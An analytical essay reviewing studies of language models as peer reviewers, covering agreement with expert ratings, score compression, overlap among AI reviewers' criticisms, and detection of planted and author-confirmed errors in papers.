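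*Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models the same rubric. Each model received a paper as a PDF in a single prompt, which told it to ignore the authors' names and institutions and to write about 1,000 words on the paper's main problems before giving ratings. GPT-5 Pro, the OpenAI model that was the study's main focus, rated 60 papers at about 96 cents each, and 45 of these also had human ratings. For Claude Opus 4.6, 33 of the rated papers had human ratings. GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 rated too few such papers to say much about either model.

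### Agreement with a second expert

The study's *Appendix A* compares the other four models on the same 33 papers, 27 of which had at least two expert ratings. These are the figures for overall quality:

| | Rank correlation with experts' mean | Adjusted to a single expert | Pearson's r | Krippendorff's alpha | Average difference from experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second expert | – | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.58 | – |
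| GPT-5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.33 | +5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.47 | −7.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.37 | −5.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.36 | −0.1 |

The adjustment matters because the experts' mean combines ratings from an average of 1.9 people per paper. A mean is less noisy than one person's rating, so a reviewer will usually correlate better with the mean than with a single expert. Multiplying by 0.87 removes this advantage. Krippendorff's alpha, like the intraclass correlation, falls when one reviewer rates papers consistently higher than another, even if both rank them in the same order.

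GPT-5 Pro does as well as a second expert on rank correlation, which is the study's headline result. This also holds on the full set of 45 papers, where the correlation is 0.44 for the model and 0.43 for the experts. But GPT-5 Pro is well behind the experts on the other two measures, while Claude Opus 4.6 comes fairly close to them.

The likely reason is that Pearson's r gives extra weight to papers with extreme ratings. Between experts, it is higher than the rank correlation, as expected if they agree on which papers are unusually good or bad but disagree about the order of the rest. Between GPT-5 Pro and the experts, it is lower. Over the 45 papers, the model's root-mean-square error was 15.4 points and its average absolute error was 10.3. Normally distributed errors with the same root-mean-square would average about 12, so the model was close to the experts on most papers and far off on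 a few.

These results come from very few papers. The 95% interval for the experts' rank correlation on the larger set runs from 0.13 to 0.66, so GPT-5 Pro could be clearly better or clearly worse than a second expert. Counting every pair of evaluators, instead of one pair per paper, lowers the experts' correlation from 0.43 to 0.38. Going from 33 papers to 45 lowers GPT-4o-mini's correlation with the experts' mean from 0.31 to 0.12. I would distrust a ranking of models based on these numbers, and *Appendix A* also advises caution about the order.

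Matching a second expert is also a modest standard, since a reviewer who captured exactly what the experts have in common would correlate with each of them at about 0.66. All of these correlations would probably be higher if the papers varied more in quality. The Unjournal selects work it expects to be influential, and its experts gave these papers an average of 74, so the study mostly tests distinctions among good papers, which are harder for human reviewers too. *Large language models for post-publication research evaluation* (2026) found that models could tell recommended articles from others with high accuracy but struggled to reproduce experts' finer ratings.

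The experts agreed much less on some of the narrower criteria. The rank correlation between their ratings was 0.36 on methods, 0.13 on global relevance and −0.03 on open science (whether others can access the data and repeat the analysis). GPT-5 Pro's ratings correlated with the experts' mean at 0.54, 0.43 and 0.13 on the same three criteria. The 0.43 for global relevance is suspiciously high, because the experts agreed so little that even a model that predicted their shared opinion perfectly would reach only about 0.47. Chance has probably raised the model's figure or lowered the experts'.

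### Score compression

When experts rated a paper very high or very low, GPT-5 Pro usually gave it a less extreme rating. Klotzbücher and colleagues call this shift towards the middle their most consistent finding. The models that reviewed ICLR papers also used a narrow part of the scale.

Part of this pull toward the middle would appear with any second reviewer. A paper with a very high expert rating often got it partly because the expert was generous, so the next reviewer will tend to rate it lower. If two experts' ratings are equally spread and have a correlation of 0.43, a paper that one expert rates 30 points above average will get about 13 points above average from the other. Comparing the spread of the AI and human ratings is a better test of compression. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) offers such evidence, since its models tended to avoid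 scores much below 3\* even when human scores went lower. The "middle" here is GPT-5 Pro's average rating of 80.6, not the midpoint of the scale.

Five invented papers show what compression does. Suppose an AI reviewer ranks them exactly as the experts do and has the same average, 72, but shrinks every distance from that average to a quarter:

| Paper | Experts | AI reviewer | AI reviewer, rounded to tens |
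|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 78 | 80 |
| B | 88 | 76 | 80 |
| C | 80 | 74 | 70 |
| D | 64 | 70 | 70 |
| E | 32 | 62 | 60 |

Before rounding, the rank correlation and Pearson's r are both 1. With a cut-off of 85, the experts pass A and B but the AI reviewer passes none, so it makes two false rejects. With a cut-off of 60, the experts fail E, which they rated at 32, but the AI reviewer passes all five papers. Compression therefore causes false rejects when the cut-off is high and false accepts when it is low.

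Rounding then also obscures the ranking, because A and B tie at 80 and a funder with money for only one project can no longer tell which is better. With steps of 20, equivalent to two-point steps on a ten-point scale, A, B and C would all get 80.

If the scores weren't rounded, anyone who knew the average and the amount of shrinkage could stretch them back to their original values. Stretching real scores also magnifies their noise, by a factor of four in this example. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* concludes that such scores are mainly useful for ranking, or for finding papers above a given percentile of the group. That is enough for choosing the best tenth of a set of papers, but not for judging safety cases, because each one has to meet a threshold.

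The models' credible intervals were narrower than the experts', which often spanned 20 to 40 points. Two experts' overall ratings of the same paper differed by 11 points on average. If their errors are independent and roughly normal, each expert's rating varies around the shared opinion with a standard deviation of about 10 points. A well-calibrated 90% interval is then about 32 points wide, so the experts' intervals are about right. Narrower intervals would be justified only for a reviewer more accurate than the experts. Someone who used the models' intervals to decide which papers need a human check would check too few.

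### Separating leniency from ranking

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, has developed a statistical framework that helps to find out why two graders disagree. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, designed it for autograders, language models that grade the answers of other models, but it can be applied to papers too. The framework assumes that each score reflects a value on a hidden continuous scale, which cutpoints divide into the scores that a grader can give. In simplified form, the hidden value is a sum:

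hidden value = overall average + grader + item + (grader × item)

The grader term measures leniency. The item term measures how good the graders collectively judge the item to be. The grader × item term measures how far one grader departs from the others on one item after accounting for general leniency, so it captures disagreements about ranking. The probability that a score exceeds a cutpoint c is 1/(1 + e^(c − hidden value)). Leniency therefore matters most for papers near the pass mark. One extra unit of leniency raises the chance of passing from 50% to 73% for a paper exactly at the mark, but only from 95% to 98% for a paper three units above it.

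Dubois and colleagues estimate each term with a range of plausible values, which is useful when there are only 33 papers. In one demonstration, human graders and autograders mostly agreed on the items but differed in how generous they were. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was below zero, but removing the grader terms raised it substantially, and the grader × item terms were close to zero. All of the paper's data are simulated, so the demonstration shows how the method works, not how real autograders behave.

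The Unjournal figures allow a rougher version of the same calculation. GPT-5 Pro's overall ratings were on average 6.4 points higher than the experts', and the square of that difference is about 17% of its mean squared error. Subtracting 6.4 from every rating would leave the other 83%, which comes from compression, disagreement about particular papers, and noise in both sets of ratings. For open science, GPT-5 Pro's ratings were on average 17 points lower than the experts', and this constant difference accounts for 38% of the mean squared error.

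In this framework, compression can be mistaken for a disagreement about ranking. The AI reviewer in the five-paper example has no leniency and ranks the papers perfectly, but its grader × item terms would be positive for E and negative for A. An analyst can avoid this mistake by checking whether the terms fall steadily as the papers get better, or by giving each grader its own slope as well as its own leniency.

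### Single runs and contamination

Repeated ratings by the same grader are needed to tell a lasting disagreement about a paper from a random fluctuation. Klotzbücher and colleagues ran each model once per paper and acknowledge that several runs could change the results. The models would probably do better, since *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* found strong evidence that averaging repeated runs improves scores.

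Contamination works in the opposite direction. The papers date from 2017 to 2025, and The Unjournal posts its evaluations online, so the models may have been trained on both, as with the older ICLR papers. Telling the models to ignore such knowledge is weak protection. GPT-5 Pro's ratings differ enough in level from the experts' that it probably did not simply recall them, but general information in its training data about which papers economists admire could still have improved its ranking. Klotzbücher and colleagues call their results a "conservative lower bound" on what AI evaluation can achieve, but that description holds only if contamination is small.

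A cleaner test would use papers whose human evaluations are not yet public. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025), an earlier version of the study, included plans for such a test, and the April 2026 version still lists it as future work.

### Coverage of the experts' criticisms

The comparison of written critiques used a different model, GPT-5.2 Pro. It listed the key problems in 14 papers, and the researchers compared its lists with the main concerns that The Unjournal's evaluation managers had drawn from the expert reviews. The study's *Results* chapter on critiques defines coverage as the share of the experts' concerns that the model also raised. GPT-5.2 Pro also judged how well each pair of criticisms matched, and any match of 30% or better counted.

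That is a low bar. If the experts had five concerns, and the model's list matched three of them at 80%, 50% and 35% and missed the others, coverage would be 60%, but the average match over all five would be only 33%. Even by this generous measure, the model raised nearly all of the experts' concerns on some papers but missed key ones on others. Using the same model as author and judge may have inflated the scores further. Human annotators are now checking the automated scores, and Klotzbücher and colleagues say the early results are consistent with them.

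The study also measures precision, the share of the model's criticisms that match a concern on the experts' list. Low precision is hard to interpret because the list includes only the concerns the managers considered most important. An unmatched criticism may be wrong or trivial, but it may also be one that an evaluator raised and the manager left off the list, or a real flaw that every expert missed. Someone has to check the criticism against the paper to find out which.

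## Expert ratings of individual criticisms in reviews of journal papers

Kim and colleagues recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in their own subfields. The papers covered the physical, biological and health sciences and came from *Nature* and its sister journals, including 73 from *Nature Communications*.

For every paper, the team found a public copy of the manuscript from before peer review, so that the AI reviewers would read what the journal's reviewers had read. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each wrote one review per paper. The team split the first-round reports of up to three human reviewers into individual criticisms by hand.

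### From correct to significant to well supported

The scientists answered up to three questions about each criticism, and a criticism had to pass one question to reach the next:

- Is it correct and clearly stated? The instructions were strict, and any slight doubt meant "not correct".
- If it is correct, is it significant? The options were "significant", "marginally significant" (typos, for example) and "not significant", for points that the review would be better without.
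- If it is at least marginally significant, does the reviewer give enough evidence for it?

Kim and colleagues call a criticism "fully positive" if it is correct, gets the top rating for significance and has enough evidence.

For example, GPT-5.2 reviewed a paper proposing a neural network that computes the quantum states of electrons in solids, and objected that the central formula did not match the algorithm. The formula multiplies two determinants, one for each direction of electron spin, while the algorithm multiplies two identical ones. To answer the first question, a scientist compares the two passages and finds that they do differ. The point is significant because the formula is the paper's main contribution and readers can't reproduce the results without knowing which version produced them. As evidence, GPT-5.2 quoted the formula and the part of the submitted code that allows for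 both versions. The criticism would therefore pass all three stages. The scientist who assessed it was impressed that GPT-5.2 had read the code, and admitted to rarely doing so because it takes too long.

This table follows 100 criticisms from each kind of reviewer through the three questions. The top-rated and lowest-rated human reviewers are those the scientists picked as best and worst on each paper.

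| Out of 100 criticisms | Correct | Correct and significant | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 94 | 50 | 48 |
| Lowest-rated human | 86 | 33 | 29 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 59 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85 | 55 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 83 | 54 | 51 |

When every paper counted equally, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the top-rated human 48.2% (p = 0.009). Claude Opus 4.5 (53.1%) and Gemini 3.0 Pro (50.2%) did not differ detectably from the top-rated human. However, on the same per-paper averages, 14% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, 16% of Claude's and 18% of Gemini's were incorrect, compared with 8% of the top-rated human's.

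### What the 60% leaves out

GPT-5.2 gains most of its lead on the second question, about significance, after which it is nine points ahead of the top-rated human. The third question adds about two more points because GPT-5.2's evidence was more often sufficient. The instructions probably explain much of the gain on significance. The prompt told the AI reviewers to raise only significant issues, at most five, and none if the paper had none. Journal reviewers had no such limit, and many list small corrections as a courtesy to the authors. They made 8.8 criticisms per review on average, compared with 4.2 for the AI reviewers.

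The cap seems to raise the AI reviewers' percentage of good criticisms, because a reviewer who submits only the best five will have a higher share of good ones, although Kim and colleagues describe it as a stricter standard for the AI reviewers. If we exclude criticisms that were correct but less than significant from both lists, 85% of the top-rated humans' remaining criticisms are fully positive, compared with 81% of GPT-5.2's.

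The comparison also looks different in totals than in percentages. The scientists gave fully positive ratings to 544 criticisms by top-rated humans and 259 by GPT-5.2. They marked 73 of the human criticisms and 58 of GPT-5.2's as incorrect. (These totals count a criticism twice if two scientists rated it.) So GPT-5.2's review gives an author slightly fewer wrong criticisms than the best human review, but only about half as many useful ones.

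When the scientists judged whole reviews, the AI and human reviewers were more evenly matched. They considered GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the top-rated human's in 48.6% of cases, Claude's in 32.1% and Gemini's in 30.3%. Against the lowest-rated human's review, the figures were 73.4%, 68.8% and 59.6%.

The ratings are noisy. Two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms and agreed on correctness for 85.8%. Because most criticisms are correct, chance would produce about 80% agreement, and kappa, which adjusts for chance, is 0.28. On significance, where GPT-5.2 came out ahead, they agreed 59.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.31. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which falls less when most ratings are in one category. It is 0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance. The scientists agreed more about which AI criticisms were wrong (kappa 0.47) than about which human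 ones were (0.12), possibly because AI mistakes are easier to recognise.

The scientists also knew which reviews came from AI, because the rating form identified them. This could have made the scientists harsher on those reviews or more easily impressed by them.

The study also used only papers that Nature-family journals eventually published, so none of the 82 manuscripts was one that reviewers found beyond repair. The results show how AI reviewers criticise strong work that still needs revision, but are little evidence of how they handle weak work, which older models scored too generously. The models may also have been trained on some of the papers and their public reviews, since the oldest paper dates from January 2020 and the AI reviews date from December 2025. Blocking the publishers' websites during the experiment doesn't remove what the models learned in training.

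### Three common failures

The scientists could add comments to their ratings, and 260 of these comments described a weakness of the AI reviewers. Kim and colleagues sorted these 260 comments into 16 categories, and the three largest contain 137 of them.

The largest group, with 54, is ignorance of what a field considers normal. One criticism from GPT-5.2 was that a particle physics paper from CERN did not publish enough detail about its fits and simulations for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The physicist who rated the criticism agreed that the details were missing, but said that CERN keeps them internally and doesn't expect authors to release them. The criticism was therefore useless as a request to these authors, even if CERN's custom is a bad one.

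Another 46 comments concern excessive demands, in which the AI reviewer asks for work beyond the paper's scope or treats a small gap as a serious one. In an invented example, the reviewer says that a study done at one hospital must be repeated in five countries before it is published. More data would make the result more convincing, but that is true of nearly every paper.

In the remaining 37 comments, the scientists found that an AI reviewer had claimed something was missing when the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a projection of air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models, which underestimate fine particles in heavily polluted regions. The paper has an equation for this correction and eight lines of text about it. Kim and colleagues blame the models' limited working memory. When an AI reviewer has read too many files, the software replaces older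 material with a summary, and details get lost. That is plausible for submissions with hundreds of code files, but the main text of a typical paper has under 9,000 words and fits easily into the memory of all three models. A model could also overlook a passage that is still in its memory.

In their introduction, Kim and colleagues attribute most incorrect criticisms to these three failures. Their analysis supports a slightly different claim, because they counted comments rather than incorrect criticisms, and the two larger categories are mostly errors of severity. The complaint about the CERN paper, for example, was accurate, so raters could judge it correct and fault only its significance. This makes little difference to an author, but someone using the review to make a decision needs the severity to be right.

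### Why three AI reviewers are not three opinions

Kim and colleagues measured overlap by comparing the criticisms of each paper in pairs, about 65,000 in total. Two criticisms match if they concern the same part of the paper and raise the same problem with it. If one reviewer objects that Figure 2 has no error bars and another dislikes its colours, their criticisms don't match, because they raise different problems with the same figure. GPT-5.4 classified the pairs. It had agreed with manual labels on 92.7% of 164 test pairs, and the team corrected the results for its error rates.

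| Who made the two criticisms | Same problem | Same part of the paper, different problem | Different parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human reviewers | 3.4% | 8.4% | 88.3% |
| A human and an AI reviewer | 5.1% | 14.8% | 80.1% |
| Two different AI reviewers | 20.9% | 20.2% | 58.9% |

In the corrected figures, AI reviewers repeat one another six times as often as humans do, but the true ratio is probably smaller. The human figure has a 95% interval from 0% to 7.7% and depends heavily on the correction. Without it, the figures would be 6.0% for humans and 20.7% for AI reviewers. The test pairs also included no pairs of human criticisms, so nobody knows whether GPT-5.4 makes the same errors on those.

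Longer reviews also lower the share of matching pairs, even when reviewers agree completely. Two reviewers who make the same four criticisms match on 4 of 16 pairs (25%), while two who make the same nine match on 9 of 81 (11%). Human reviews in the study were about twice as long as AI reviews. After allowing for length, an AI criticism still has about three times as many matches in another AI reviewer's list (roughly 0.9) as a human criticism has in another human's (roughly 0.3).

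An editor who adds reviewers to a panel wants them to find problems that the others missed. One AI reviewer raised 26.9% of the criticisms that a human reviewer had made, about the same as a second human did (25.8%). Three AI reviewers together raised 46.3%. If each had found its 26.9% independently of the others, the three would have reached

1 − (1 − 0.269)³ = 61%

and two would have reached 47%. By this measure, three AI reviewers are worth about two independent ones. The calculation gives the same answer for fully positive human criticisms, of which one AI reviewer raised 36.3% and three raised 59.2%. It is somewhat unfair to the AI reviewers, because some problems are easier to spot than others and a human panel would therefore fall short of the independent figure as well.

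The overlap has several likely causes. All three models worked from the same prompt, with six criteria in order of priority, and had to put the most important points first. Editors, by contrast, often pick human reviewers for their different expertise. The models have probably also learned from much of the same text. Criticisms within a single AI review matched one another less often (13.5%) than criticisms by different models did, so each model spread its points over the paper, but models from different companies picked the same main ones.

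Some of this agreement is surely deserved, since every competent reviewer should notice a real and obvious flaw. But the agreement is hard to interpret. When three people with different training independently object to the same step in a proof, that is good evidence against the step, whereas three AI reviewers may all demand data that a field never publishes because they share a habit. In a safety decision, it would be worse if they all missed the same flaw.

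About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms (26.0%) matched none from any human reviewer of the same paper. These were correct nearly as often as the others (81.8% against 84.4%), though the scientists less often considered them significant. Of these new criticisms, 48.1% were fully positive, the same rate as for the top-rated humans, so about one AI criticism in eight was both new and fully positive. Replacing the human panel with the three AI reviewers would lose much more than they added. They commented on the same parts of the paper as the humans in 83.0% of cases, but more than half of the specific human criticisms would have disappeared.

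### AI reviews against well-paid human reviews

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, make a much stronger claim for AI reviewers. They used 124 draft papers that university faculty had sent to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on manuscripts before journal submission. The service had collected 134 human reviews of these drafts, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated the quality of their reviews as high or very high.

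Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two reviews of each draft, one with only the manuscript and the guidelines given to the human reviewers, and the other with a purpose-built prompt and web access, using about 12 searches per review. GPT-5.5, from a different company, then judged the AI and human reviews with their sources hidden. It first identified the topics relevant to each paper, so that a paper without figures would not be judged on its figures, and then compared the reviews on those topics. Former editors of major journals judged a sample of the review pairs, also with the sources hidden.

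The AI reviews beat the human reviews by wide margins on every criterion. They cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. King and Worthington had expected a mixed result. To test whether an AI judge would favor AI prose, they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style.

Kim and colleagues built a benchmark in which an AI judge, instead of a scientist, applies the three questions to new reviews. On single ratings, the AI judges they tested agreed with scientists about as often as scientists agreed with one another. Yet GPT-5.2's fully positive rate was 88.9% on the benchmark, compared with 60.0% when scientists did the rating. Gemini 3.0 Pro's was 53.4%, compared with 50.2%. The benchmark used 78 papers and a later version of the reviewing software, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 29 points. Kim and colleagues report that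 AI judges can be too lenient towards technically detailed criticisms. An AI judge could therefore be right about most individual points and still greatly exaggerate one reviewer's lead over another. For this reason, the former editors' verdict in King and Worthington's study deserves more weight, even though they saw only a sample.

The two studies also differ on accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers made incorrect criticisms more often than the best human reviewer, and King and Worthington found the opposite. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than the models in the Nature-family study and may make fewer mistakes. But the studies also checked the criticisms differently. King and Worthington compared each claim with the manuscript, which would expose a false statement that the authors had omitted a correction, but not a demand that specialists in the field consider absurd.

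### Two journal comparisons that point in opposite directions

Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok compared ChatGPT's reviews with human reviews of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, a general medical journal, and the human reviews were better. According to King and Worthington, the human reviews contained more detailed and more varied substantive points. Klotzbücher and colleagues add that the AI reviews focused less on interpretation and originality. Rajakumar and colleagues conclude that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks critical judgement and awareness of context.

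The comparison that favours AI comes from a cardiology journal. Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a peer reviewer*, compared 77 human reviews of 40 manuscripts, half of which the journal had accepted, with 41 reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Two investigators rewrote all the reviews in a common format to hide their origin, and two editors scored them blind, from 0 to 2 on each of seven criteria. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 points out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4.

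Zancanaro and colleagues report that AI scored significantly higher on focus, balance, suggestions, precision and conclusiveness. The difference on a sixth criterion, understanding of the manuscript, was also significant by their own threshold (p = 0.031), but they call it modest. Only politeness showed no clear difference. The design's weak point is that the investigators who rewrote the reviews knew the source of each one and could have unintentionally improved or damaged some of them.

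Preliminary results from a study at the BMJ also favour AI reviews. In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues report that a single editor rated 35 reviews of five submissions. On a five-point scale for identifying strengths and weaknesses, AI reviews scored 4.1 and human reviews 2.7. With so few submissions, the gap could easily change in the full study of 200.

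The *BMJ Open* and cardiology results can both be right. The cardiology editors scored each review separately, on qualities such as focus and balance that a model can supply every time. Varied content counted for more in the *BMJ Open* comparison, and human reviewers also differed from one another far more than AI reviewers did in the Nature-family study. An editor might well prefer any AI review to any human one, yet learn more from three human reviews than from three AI reviews.

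### Better reviews without better verdicts

The cardiology study also compared each review's recommendation with the editor's decision. AI reviews matched the decision on 27 of 40 manuscripts (67.5%). The majority recommendation of the human reviewers matched it on 23 of 32 (71.9%), excluding ties. Half of the manuscripts were accepted, so random guessing would match about half of the decisions. The AI reviews were clearly better written by the editors' standards, but their recommendations were no better than the humans' and not far above chance.

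Zancanaro and colleagues describe the AI verdicts as "non-inferior", but 40 manuscripts are too few to support that claim. The data are consistent with an AI disadvantage of about 25 percentage points or an advantage of about 17. The comparison is also uneven, because the editor read the human reviews before deciding and never saw the AI ones.

AI and human reviewers also tended to disagree with the editor on the same manuscripts. AI and human recommendations agreed in 87.2% of comparisons, although each matched the editor's decision only about two thirds of the time. If their disagreements with the editor had been unrelated, AI and human reviewers would have agreed in only about 56% of comparisons. Perhaps the editor considered things that no reviewer was asked about, such as how well the topic suited the journal. Rejection also did not prove that a paper was bad, because all 40 manuscripts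 were eventually published somewhere.

Older models' comments and verdicts can have little to do with a manuscript's quality. In *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers*, Moshirfar, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 300 ophthalmology manuscripts to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. Human reviewers recommended rejection in 73% of cases and each model in 2%. The models' comments were about as favourable for manuscripts that the editor rejected as for those he accepted. GPT-4o brought up novelty in 75% of its reviews and sample size in 60%. Such remarks are often true, but they don't help an editor tell one manuscript from another.

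The newer models write far more specific criticisms, but a review can consist mostly of good criticisms and still reach the wrong verdict. Suppose some of the control group in a drug trial received the drug by mistake, which can't be repaired, and the paper also has four flaws that can. A review that documents only the four repairable flaws would score 100% in Kim and colleagues' scheme and would wrongly recommend revision. One that identifies the problem with the control group and adds four quibbles about wording would score 20%, even though it would rightly recommend rejection.

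King and Worthington's study can't settle the matter, because rapidPeer tells its reviewers not to dwell on whether a paper meets a journal's standard, so there are no verdicts to compare. King and Worthington also didn't measure whether authors improved their papers more after reading the AI reviews. Someone deciding whether a paper's conclusion holds needs to know how often an AI reviewer misses the flaw that overturns it. Measuring that requires papers with errors the experimenters already know about.

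## Finding planted errors at the AAAI-26 conference

Researchers can plant errors in papers and count how many an AI reviewer finds. One such test accompanied the first use of AI reviews on every paper at a major conference, the 2026 AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The conference received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) that all 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review got one labelled AI review and at least two human reviews. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote all the AI reviews in less than a day, at under $1 per paper.

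### How the system wrote a review

The software first converted each PDF into text with the equations and tables spelled out, because GPT-5 had misread both in early trials. GPT-5 then went through five stages, each with its own instructions and the results of the earlier stages:

- Story: whether the evidence supports the paper's account of the problem and its own contribution.
- Presentation: whether a researcher can follow the text.
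- Evaluations: whether the baselines, data, metrics and statistics are adequate. GPT-5 could run Python code here.
- Correctness: whether the equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables are right, again with Python.
- Significance: how the paper compares with closely related published work, which GPT-5 looked up on the web.

GPT-5 compiled the findings into a draft, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and wrote a corrected version. A second model, o4-mini, screened the finished reviews for bias, offensive language and revealed identities, and people inspected the reviews it flagged. This screening could not catch scientific mistakes, because o4-mini did not have access to the papers.

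The AI review gave no score or recommendation and replaced no human reviewer, but senior reviewers and area chairs could read it when they chose which papers to promote to the second phase. Authors could answer their reviews only if their paper was promoted, so a mistaken AI criticism could help eliminate a paper in the first phase without any reply.

### The 783 planted errors

Biswas and colleagues had GPT-5.4 edit the source files of 120 papers from the previous year's conference. Each edit planted one error of a kind that one of the five stages should catch, such as a missing baseline or a misinterpreted result. The full system and a simpler version with a single prompt and no stages each reviewed all 783 altered versions. Another language model judged whether each review explicitly identified the planted error. Two people also judged whether a reviewer ought to report the errors, using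 a sample of 35.

| Kind of error | Number planted | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system | Sampled errors that both people considered worth reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35.3% | 67.3% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 173 | 41.6% | 56.6% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 159 | 51.6% | 75.5% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 144 | 61.1% | 76.4% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 154 | 26.0% | 44.8% | 3 of 7 |
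| All | 783 | 42.9% | 63.9% | 22 of 35 |

The stages clearly help, but the 63.9% is hard to interpret. The system did worst on the two kinds of error that the human checkers most often dismissed, so some of its misses may be trivial edits that a sensible reviewer would not mention. But a language model invented the errors, and it may tend to invent ones that language models notice.

The final reviews also left out some errors that the system had found. The significance stage identified 82 of the 154 significance errors, but the final reviews mentioned only 69.

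### What a 76% detection rate means for a fatal flaw

If a paper's one fatal flaw is a wrong step in its main proof, and the system finds such flaws as often as it found planted correctness errors, there is a 24% chance that the review won't mention the flaw. If the review mentions it, a reader still has to recognise it as fatal among the other criticisms.

How much a clean review should reassure anyone also depends on how common fatal flaws are and how often the system reports one in a sound paper. Biswas and colleagues don't give this false alarm rate, so the rates below are invented:

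| Papers with a fatal flaw | False alarm rate | Flagged papers that are really flawed | Unflagged papers that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 46% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 30% | 22% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 10% | 88% | 21% |

In the first row, 100 of every 1,000 papers are flawed. The system flags 76 of them, along with 90 of the 900 sound papers. Of the 834 papers it doesn't flag, 24 are flawed. If half of the papers were flawed, the same system would leave 570 unflagged, and 120 of those, about one in five, would be flawed.

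Running the same model again may not catch many more errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and found that rerunning the general-purpose models caught no more. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. But the eleven systems on his leaderboard made more than 3,600 comments on those papers, and someone would have to check them.

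Human reviewers may be no better at finding planted errors. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw.

### False alarms

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured false alarms as well as detection. They planted 357 errors in recent astrophysics and machine learning papers and had AI reviewers examine both the altered papers and the originals. Automated judges, mostly language models, then assessed the criticisms of the originals and, for most of the AI reviewers, rated fewer than 10% as clearly false.

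That figure is a share of criticisms, not of papers, so it can't fill the gap in the table above. The team's own system, Skepthical, made 106 criticisms of 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, or about seven per paper, of which the judges called three false. Nearly every sound paper would be flagged if a single criticism were enough to flag it.

Many of these criticisms are probably right, since published papers contain plenty of real mistakes. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts confirmed 263 of 316 mistakes (83%) that a GPT-5 checker had reported in published AI papers. It is harder to tell a fatal mistake from a harmless one. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three open models reported "clear errors" in most of the published articles they read. Even if these errors were real, finding them in most articles would not help anyone decide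 which ones to retract.

False alarms were most common in mathematics. Across the leading systems, the judges rejected 30% of mathematical criticisms in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Skepthical's own mathematics module judged these criticisms, so the comparison may favour Skepthical. The result is still worrying, because a wrong step in a proof can invalidate a paper.

### Which planted errors go unnoticed

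The share of errors found depends heavily on the model and its instructions. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three models a one-sentence instruction to write a referee report. GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 11.9%. Detailed instructions on what to check raised Gemini's share to 37.3%. They also raised the share for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by 32 percentage points, as it began to write and run its own checks. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two weaker open models found 12.1% of errors when asked for a review and 22.2% when asked to verify the paper.

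OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 human conference reviews, found under 2% of the planted errors in either field.

Detection rates also vary by type of error. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026), the best system found 71.6% of errors overall, including 85% of errors in experimental design or analysis but only 47% of small changes to equations. Misquoted sources are even harder to catch when the reviewer doesn't read the source. In the astrophysics papers, Skepthical, which has to retrieve and read the cited papers, found 47% of citation errors, while no other system found more than 27%.

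All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were omissions. For example, he deleted one paper's statements about preregistration and about reporting all measures and exclusions. Without them, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published the one that worked. An AI reviewer that checks only what a paper contains will pass a paper with this kind of omission.

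### Errors that the authors themselves confirmed

Planted errors are convenient because the experimenter knows exactly where they are, but papers that their authors withdrew or corrected provide a more realistic test. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) tested models on 245 withdrawn papers, about half of them in mathematics, whose authors had stated the critical error. Each model could list up to five problems per paper, and a paper counted as a hit if two AI judges agreed that one of them was the stated error.

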